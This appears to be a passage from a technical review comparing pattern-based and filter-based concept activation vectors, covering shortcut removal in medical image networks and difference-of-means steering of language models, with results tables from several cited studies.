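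The design of the experiment favours the pattern-CAV. If images with and without a concept are alike in every other way, the average of the paired differences equals the difference of means, which is the pattern-CAV. The timestamp and brightness experiments come close to this condition within the affected class, because the researchers added the concept artificially. The results therefore show that filters can point well away from the concept in a real network, but they are weaker evidence of how well pattern-CAVs work for naturally occurring concepts.

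### When another concept follows the label

The pattern-CAV is unaffected by distractors only if they are independent of the concept label. If a distractor is more common in images with the concept, it does not average out.

Suppose the concept again adds (1, 0), while a second concept adds (0, 1) and appears in 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. The second neuron's average is 0.8 in the positive group and 0.2 in the negative group, so the difference of means is (1, 0.6). This is 31 degrees from the true direction, and collecting more examples with the same imbalance wouldn't correct the error.

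The filter does better here. With independent noise of variance 0.1, the variance within each group is 0.1 for the first neuron. For the second it is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26, because only some images in the group contain the second concept. Linear discriminant analysis divides each difference of means by the variance, which gives (1/0.1, 0.6/0.26), or about (10, 2.3), only 13 degrees from the correct direction.

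But the filter doesn't always have the smaller error when concepts are correlated. The table lists the errors for several versions of the two examples. In the last two rows, the second concept has the direction (0.71, 0.71), so it partly overlaps with the first.

| What else is in the images | Independent noise variance | Error of the difference of means | Error of the discriminant weights |
|---|---|---|---|
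| Unrelated distractor along the diagonal | 0.1 | 0° | 40° |
| Correlated concept, perpendicular | 0.1 | 31° | 13° |
| Correlated concept, perpendicular | 0.01 | 31° | 2° |
| Correlated concept, along the diagonal | 0.1 | 17° | 10° |
| Correlated concept, along the diagonal | 0.01 | 17° | 39° |

When there is little noise, the filter becomes almost perpendicular to the second concept. This brings it close to the true direction only if the two concepts are perpendicular.

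Delzer and Bender warn about this problem in their reproducibility study of April 2026. When a shortcut correlates with the class, a pattern-CAV computed from images of all classes mixes the shortcut's direction with the directions of features that legitimately define the class. They therefore use images from a single class. In the example, if the second concept defines the class, every image in the reduced set contains it, and the difference of means returns to (1, 0).

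This requires a class that contains enough images both with and without the shortcut. It also doesn't remove correlations within the class. If bandages are more common on large moles, a direction estimated only from melanoma images could still mix the bandage with mole size.

### Making correlated concepts perpendicular

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) call a CAV "entangled" if it also represents a second concept. For example, a CAV labelled "striped" might also encode "red", so a test of the model's sensitivity to stripes would include its sensitivity to red. They recommend checking whether the similarities between CAVs for related concepts make sense. In a skin cancer application, they found that the choice of negative examples could also substantially change a CAV's meaning.

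Pattern-CAVs become entangled too. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) computed them for CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces labelled with 40 attributes. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had very similar vectors. When the researchers added the vector for "necktie" to an image generator's internal representation, the generated faces also gained moustaches and glasses.

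Their solution is to estimate all the CAVs together, with a penalty on pairs that aren't perpendicular:

loss = pattern loss + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

The pattern loss is the error of the second regression above, summed over the concepts. The rows of C are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, so CCᵀ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero when all the CAVs are mutually perpendicular, and α sets its weight.

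Suppose the two concepts in the example above are equally common. Their pattern-CAVs are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.88. Turning both outwards by the same angle until they are perpendicular gives the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1). But if the true directions were only 45 degrees apart, at least one vector in any perpendicular pair would be off by 22.5 degrees or more. Erogullari and colleagues argue that a layer with many more neurons than concepts has enough room for perpendicular directions, but that doesn't show that the network uses them.

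On CelebA and on a version of FunnyBirds where certain beaks and tails appeared together 70% of the time, the method made the CAVs almost perfectly perpendicular. On average, they still separated images with and without each concept nearly as well as before. In one network, separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". Very large values of α sharply reduced separation because the penalty then outweighs the examples.

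Erogullari and colleagues judge whether a direction is correct by how well it separates images, which is questionable because filter-CAVs separate images better but are less well aligned. Their test with known objects gives stronger evidence. They printed a timestamp on 40% of the images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without.

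To see what each timestamp CAV had captured, they multiplied it by the activations of an image and used LRP to pass the result back to the pixels. The ordinary pattern-CAV highlighted both the timestamp and the box, while the new one put a larger share of the relevance on the timestamp. This is the desired result, because the timestamp and the box are clearly separate objects. It's harder to say what a perpendicular direction for "smiling" should leave out, because smiling itself raises the cheeks.

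Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues argue that, in practice, such penalties barely narrow the choice of direction unless one trains many CAVs together, because a layer with thousands of neurons has an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

### One direction to write and another to read

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that a concept needs both kinds of direction. The encoding direction corresponds to the pattern and is what the network adds to its activations when the concept is present. The decoding direction corresponds to the filter and measures how much of the concept is there. They model the activations of an image patch as

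a = Σ_i α_i s_i + distractors + constant

where s_i is the encoding direction of concept i and α_i is the amount of that concept. The decoding direction w_i should satisfy w_iᵀs_i = 1 and be perpendicular both to the distractors and to the encoding directions of all other concepts.

This allows encoding directions that aren't perpendicular to each other. Suppose there are no distractors and the encoding directions are s₁ = (1, 0) and s₂ = (0.71, 0.71). The matching decoding directions are (1, −1) and (0, 1.41). If a patch contains 2 units of the first concept and 3 of the second, its activations are about (4.12, 2.12), and the decoding directions return 2 and 3. Using s₁ to measure the first concept would give 4.12 instead of 2.

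The method finds these pairs without concept labels. It clusters the activations of image patches, learns a linear detector for each cluster, and estimates the encoding directions with the covariance formula, using the detector's output as the signal. It then uses a data set with labelled concepts to name the clusters.

Doumanoglou and colleagues note that the independence assumption is "easily violated in practice". For example, a patch that shows a car usually doesn't show a tree, so the two signals are negatively correlated. They therefore apply the formula only to patches that contain the concept. This works because a detector's output varies among those patches. With yes-or-no labels, the labels would all be the same, and the formula would divide by a variance of zero. The signals must still be independent among the remaining patches, which may not be true if, say, patches with more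 car also contain more road.

They tested the method on artificial data with three concepts, two distractors and eight dimensions. When they supplied the true signal values, the covariance formula's estimates aligned perfectly with the true directions if they used only patches containing the concept, but were less reliable if they used all patches. The complete method also found the true directions without being given the signal values. Its estimates were worse without the requirement that each decoding direction be perpendicular to the other concepts' encoding directions. Because the data exactly followed the model that the method assumes, these results don't show how well the method recovers the directions in a real network.

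Having both directions also makes it possible to divide a prediction among concepts and image patches. In networks that average over all positions just before the output layer, the contribution of concept i in one patch is proportional to

(w_classᵀ s_i) · (amount of concept i in the patch − baseline amount)

where w_class contains the output layer's weights for the class. The first factor uses the encoding direction to calculate how much one unit of the concept changes the class score, while the second uses the decoding direction to measure how many units the patch contains.

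### Why accuracy is a poor guide to alignment

A CAV's classifier can detect a concept accurately without having learned it, so Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tried other tests on ResNet-50 besides accuracy, the measure researchers often use. In one test, they replaced the backgrounds of the test photographs with random images, so that a classifier could no longer recognise a horse by its pasture. In another, they measured how much of the positive evidence for the concept came from the object itself.

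The table gives their results with 50 positive and 50 negative training examples per concept. The third kind of CAV is trained with hand-marked outlines of the objects to respond only inside them. The last column gives the average cosine similarity between CAVs for different concepts. A high value suggests that the vectors share unwanted features.

| CAV | Accuracy | Accuracy with random backgrounds | Evidence from the object | Similarity between concepts |
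|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 82.9% | 55.1% | 16.1% | 0.09 |
| Pattern-CAV | 80.4% | 53.5% | 14.3% | 0.21 |
| Trained on outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 23.1% | 0.34 |

The CAVs trained on outlines were the least accurate on ordinary photographs but the most accurate on images with random backgrounds, so choosing a CAV by its accuracy on ordinary photographs would have meant choosing the wrong one for random backgrounds. With random backgrounds, none of the three did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the drop in accuracy may have occurred because the altered images look unnatural.

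Pattern-CAVs did slightly worse than classifier weights on every measure in the table. This doesn't contradict the alignment experiments, because the concepts were different. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps that were mostly unrelated to the rest of the image, whereas horses in ordinary photographs often appear with grass, as in the example where a second concept varies with the label. The accuracy and evidence measures also use the CAV as a detector, and Pahde and colleagues recommend filter-CAVs for detection. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues didn't compare activations for the same photograph with and without the horse, which would have tested the direction more directly.

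With only ten examples, the two kinds of CAV were almost identical. As the number grew to 250, the classifiers became more accurate but the pattern-CAVs did not. If 99 out of 100 horse photographs show a pasture, a single horse on a beach barely changes the average, while a classifier can adjust its boundary to fit that photograph. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues therefore recommend pattern-CAVs when examples are scarce, classifiers when they are plentiful, and outlines when the concept is an object already marked in the images.

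## What the corrected direction changes in practice

Researchers usually compute a CAV to test whether a network is sensitive to a concept, to stop the network from relying on a shortcut, or to steer what a language model writes, not just to classify photographs. For these purposes, a CAV that points the wrong way can do harm even if it comes from an accurate classifier.

### Testing sensitivity

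Pahde and colleagues built a small example in which the correct sensitivity to a concept is zero. A linear model with weights (1, −1) separates two classes, and the concept, which appears in some examples of one class, adds (1, 1) to the activations. The two changes cancel in the output, so the model ignores the concept. When they rotated a distractor, the sensitivity measured with the pattern-CAV stayed at zero at every angle, while that measured with the filter-CAV varied.

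Suppose the distractor affects only the first neuron, with a variance of 1, and both neurons also have independent noise with a variance of 0.1. The best filter is proportional to (1, 11), because the second neuron is much less noisy. Scaled to length 1, it gives a sensitivity of about −0.9. If the distractor affects only the second neuron, the filter becomes proportional to (11, 1) and the sensitivity is about 0.9, even though the model is the same.

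A TCAV score, the share of images for which the sensitivity is positive, would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Repeating the test with new examples wouldn't reveal the error, because the filter tilts the same way each time. The pattern-CAV has only small random errors, so its scores would average about 0.5, the value for a concept that has no influence.

Pahde and colleagues also ran the test on the artificial birds, where one part defines each class and all other parts are random. A network trained on these images has to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the score's average distance from 0.5 over the ten classes was the maximum possible, 0.5, with pattern-CAVs and smaller with filter-CAVs from four kinds of linear classifier. In ResNet-18, every kind of CAV gave the maximum distance.

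Maps of the sensitivity at each image position suggest why the filters underperformed. For birds defined by their wings, the pattern-CAV located the wing and gave it a positive influence. The filter-CAV in VGG-16 added so much negative noise elsewhere in the image that the total sensitivity became negative.

Every concept in this experiment matters, so the experiment can reveal only missed influences. The measure also ignores whether an influence is positive or negative, so a CAV that made the wing seem to count against its class in every image would still get a perfect result.

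### Removing a shortcut

Class artifact compensation (ClArC) is a family of methods that use a CAV to make a trained network ignore a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues tested a version called right-reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which continues the network's training with an extra penalty:

loss = classification loss + λ · (Σ_i h_i · ∂y/∂a_i)²

Here h is the CAV of the shortcut, a_i are the activations of the chosen layer, y is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum in brackets is the sensitivity that TCAV measures. Squaring it penalises the network for reacting to the shortcut in either direction.

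If the CAV is wrong, the network can avoid the penalty and keep the shortcut. In the two-neuron example of the previous section, the concept added (1, 0) to the activations and the filter was (0.6, −0.5). A network whose gradient is (0.5, 0.6) has a sensitivity of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 along this filter, so it is not penalized, but adding the concept still raises its output by 0.5. With the pattern-CAV, (1, 0), the penalty would be 0.25λ.

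The table shows results for skin images with two shortcuts, a timestamp that the researchers inserted and band-aids that were already in the photographs. Relevance is the share of LRP relevance that falls on the shortcut, so lower is better. Accuracy is for images without the shortcut.

| Network and shortcut | Accuracy before | Accuracy, SVM filter | Accuracy, pattern | Relevance before | Relevance, SVM filter | Relevance, pattern |
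|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, band-aid | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18, band-aid | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

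The pattern-CAV clearly helped in VGG-16. In the other two networks, relevance on the shortcut hardly changed with either kind of CAV. The pattern-CAV also sometimes reduced accuracy there, for example from 0.84 to 0.76 on clean images in ResNet-18.

The pattern-based correction did make the timestamp much less damaging to ResNet-18's accuracy. When the researchers put the timestamp on every test image, accuracy was 0.54 before correction, 0.59 with the SVM filter and 0.73 with the pattern. The LRP heatmaps, however, barely changed. For the brightness shortcut in the hand X-rays, a filter from logistic regression worked better in ResNet-18 than the pattern-CAV, reaching 0.74 on the altered images compared with 0.67.

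Band-aids had little effect on ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, so there was little to correct. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern-CAV lowered accuracy by three percentage points both with and without band-aids.

### A comparison of correction methods

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared two ClArC methods with three others under conditions they considered realistic for medicine. They used nine data sets from five image collections, four of which came in two versions with different distributions of the shortcut. The shortcuts were background brightness, watermark opacity, a person's sex, the colour cast of a hospital's microscope images and the size of an ovarian follicle. Outside the follicle collection, each data set had 800 training images and 200 validation images, and its rarest combinations of class and shortcut had only eight training images and two validation images.

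Besides RR-ClArC, they tested projective ClArC (P-ClArC), which inserts a fixed step into the network:

a′ = a − v(vᵀa) + v(vᵀz)

The vector v is the CAV scaled to length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the shortcut. The step replaces the activations' component along v with that of z. With the tilted filter from the two-neuron example, it would turn the concept's contribution of (1, 0) into (0.41, 0.49), so much of the shortcut would remain. Even with a correct CAV, the step changes every image and every class, so it can remove legitimate information that lies partly in the same direction.

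Two of the other methods don't use explanations. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer on a small balanced set of images, and group DRO gives more weight to groups where the network does badly. The remaining method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), uses a generative model to alter an image just enough to change the network's decision. A teacher then judges whether the image's true class has changed. If it hasn't, the network has probably reacted to a shortcut, and CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label.

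The measure was the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. A network that relies entirely on the shortcut gets two combinations right and two wrong, so its average is 50%.

| Method | Average of nine data sets | Squares, first version | Blond hair, second version | Microscope images, second version | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 51.1% | 76.2% | 75.4% | 72.5% |
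| Deep feature reweighting | 68.8% | 52.1% | 76.9% | 81.8% | 82.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 61.3% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 81.5% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.6% | 78.6% | 75.1% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 94.5% | 87.2% | 75.4% | 83.9% |

CFKD, which needs no CAV, performed best on six of the nine data sets. But Bender had also helped develop CFKD, so the study tests ClArC more independently than it tests CFKD. The teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, and it gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. CFKD also needed the most computation.

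The table doesn't compare pattern-CAVs with filter-CAVs, because Delzer and Bender treated the choice between them as a setting to tune on the validation images. They report that for P-ClArC, pattern-CAVs did better than SVM filters most of the time. For the follicles, they used the validation images to choose an SVM filter, which gave the 76.6% in the table. A pattern-CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%, but the validation data were too sparse to show that it was better.

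All the methods except CFKD also need labels that show which images contain the shortcut. The results above use the true labels, which are rarely available in practice. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, on the five data sets where it gave usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they had to mark the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map. Even then, only 20% of the images they assigned to one of the rare watermark groups belonged there.

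With these labels, P-ClArC still improved the network on all five data sets. RR-ClArC was less reliable. On the follicles it fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network, partly because inaccurate labels in the validation set led the researchers to select poor versions of the corrected network.

### Detecting a concept

The filter is usually better for deciding whether a concept is present. In the two-neuron example, its tilt cancelled much of the distractor and more than halved the error rate.

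Pahde and colleagues recommend filter-CAVs for concept bottleneck models for the same reason. These models turn an image's activations into scores for concepts such as "stripes" and "mane", then predict the class from those scores with a linear classifier. The classifier's weights can compensate for a CAV that points slightly away from its concept, but the scores must separate images with the concept from images without it.

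### The same estimator in language models

Researchers who steer language models commonly use the pattern-CAV for yes-or-no labels under the name "difference of means". They compute it from texts that express a concept and texts that don't, and add a multiple of it to the model's activations while it writes:

a′ = a + α(m₁ − m₀)

The number α sets how strong the push is. In this field, a filter-CAV is called a linear probe.

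The method seems to have reached language models independently of neuroimaging. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) traces it to Li and colleagues (2023), who shifted a model's activations towards truthful statements. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) then used the same direction to detect whether a statement is true. They argue for it by objecting that logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce interference from other features. This closely resembles the argument about distractors, but they take the idea of interference from research on how neural networks store many features in few neurons.

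Marks and Tegmark found the difference of means about as accurate as logistic regression for classification, and more effective at changing the model's answers. *MURANO* (2026) repeated their intervention on a LLaMA-2 model. The effect is measured on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements as confidently as true ones. Adding the direction to false statements scored 0.88 (0.85 in the original), and subtracting it from true statements scored 0.98 (0.97 in the original).

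*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader comparison, using 500 concepts in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2, with 72 texts that express each concept and 72 that don't. It measures detection by how often a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. For steering, another language model gave the output three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero.

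| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The two directions were equally good at detection, but the difference of means was more than twice as good at steering. The distinction between filter and pattern predicts the steering result, but it also predicts that the probe should be better at detection. Perhaps it wasn't because 144 examples are too few to learn how to cancel the noise. Both directions did much worse than asking for the concept.

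One language model wrote the example texts with the concept and the model to be steered wrote those without it, so both directions may partly represent a difference in writing style. Matched pairs avoid this problem. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses both kinds of direction, points out that subtracting the means of paired texts cancels whatever the two texts share.

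The difference of means doesn't always steer better. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tried several truth directions on 48 combinations of model and data set and counted how often each one significantly changed the output. The difference of means had the lowest success rate, followed by an ordinary SVM. Two methods that were more elaborate did better, though their effect varied across combinations.

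### A thousand concept vectors

In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) applied the difference of means to 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as pursuing a goal honestly and exploiting the reward system. Language models used a one-sentence description of each pair to write 1,000 stories for each side. Matched stories from the two sides had the same setting, language and genre, so that they would differ only in the concept. The approximately two million stories cost roughly $500 in total.

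The researchers measured how many stories it takes to compute a stable direction. With eight stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, with detection scores of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, computed from different sets of eight stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per side, the similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93, and with 500 it exceeded 0.99. A vector can therefore detect a concept well while its direction is still unstable, which is another reason not to judge a direction by its accuracy.

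A stable direction can still mix two correlated concepts, for example if the stories about deception also contain more fear. The researchers therefore searched for each concept in real conversations and web pages, where another language model confirmed at least one example of every concept. This shows that the vectors respond to the right concept but doesn't rule out that they also respond to something else.

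In steering tests on three models, average scores were 1.18 to 1.27 at the best layer and strength, on the 0 to 2 scale used in *AxBench*. The study didn't compare the difference of means with probe weights, so it shows that the difference of means works for many concepts, but not that it works better than a filter. The scores also aren't comparable with the 0.239 in *AxBench*, because Scherbakov and colleagues wrote prompts about each concept's theme, whereas Wu and colleagues often asked the model to bring a concept into an answer about something unrelated.

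### Directions that depend on the context

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why the context matters so much. They measure a concept by the total probability of the words that express it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small step along a direction, the change in this probability is approximately

σ(Δz) · σ(r) · corr(r, Δz)

Here Δz contains the changes in the logits, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity (how strongly the step affects the output), responsiveness (how open the context is to the concept) and alignment (whether the step favours words that express the concept).

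Suppose refusal words have a total probability of 20%, and a step raises their logits by 0.1 without changing any others. The factors are 0.04, 0.4 and 1, so the probability rises by about their product, 0.016. If the total probability starts at 0.1%, the same step raises it by only about 0.0001. This could help explain why steering did so poorly when the concept was unrelated to the question.

Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models. The difference of means had 26.4% more capacity than probe weights, so a step of the same length along it changed the output more. They then trained probes that could use only the high-capacity directions, about 128 per layer. These probes steered 17% to 118% better than ordinary probes, depending on the model, and often about as well as the difference of means. Their detection accuracy was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%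 for ordinary probes. Ordinary probes are therefore weaker at steering partly because they rely on directions that help recognise the concept but have little effect on what the model writes.

The most serious problem they found for any fixed vector is that the direction that best promotes a concept changes with the context. They calculated the best direction for each context, then tested it in others. In early layers, it had less than 10% of the alignment of the direction calculated for the new context, and in later layers at most 40%. A direction with low alignment can even make the concept less likely, and better estimates of a single direction can't solve this problem.

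The model could still represent the concept with a stable pattern across contexts, even if the most effective way to promote it varies. Shafran and Geva calculated the best directions from gradients, which can differ from patterns, as in the linear models from neuroimaging.

Some newer methods adapt the intervention to the context. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) trains small changes to a model's attention weights, and the effect of these changes on the activations depends on the text. In the paper's tests with the *AxBench* ratings, this method scored 1.51 on the smaller Gemma 2 model and 1.52 on the larger one, while prompting scored 1.05 and 1.24. The training data came from the same source as the benchmark but covered different concepts. Unlike a difference of means, the method doesn't produce a direction that could also measure the concept.
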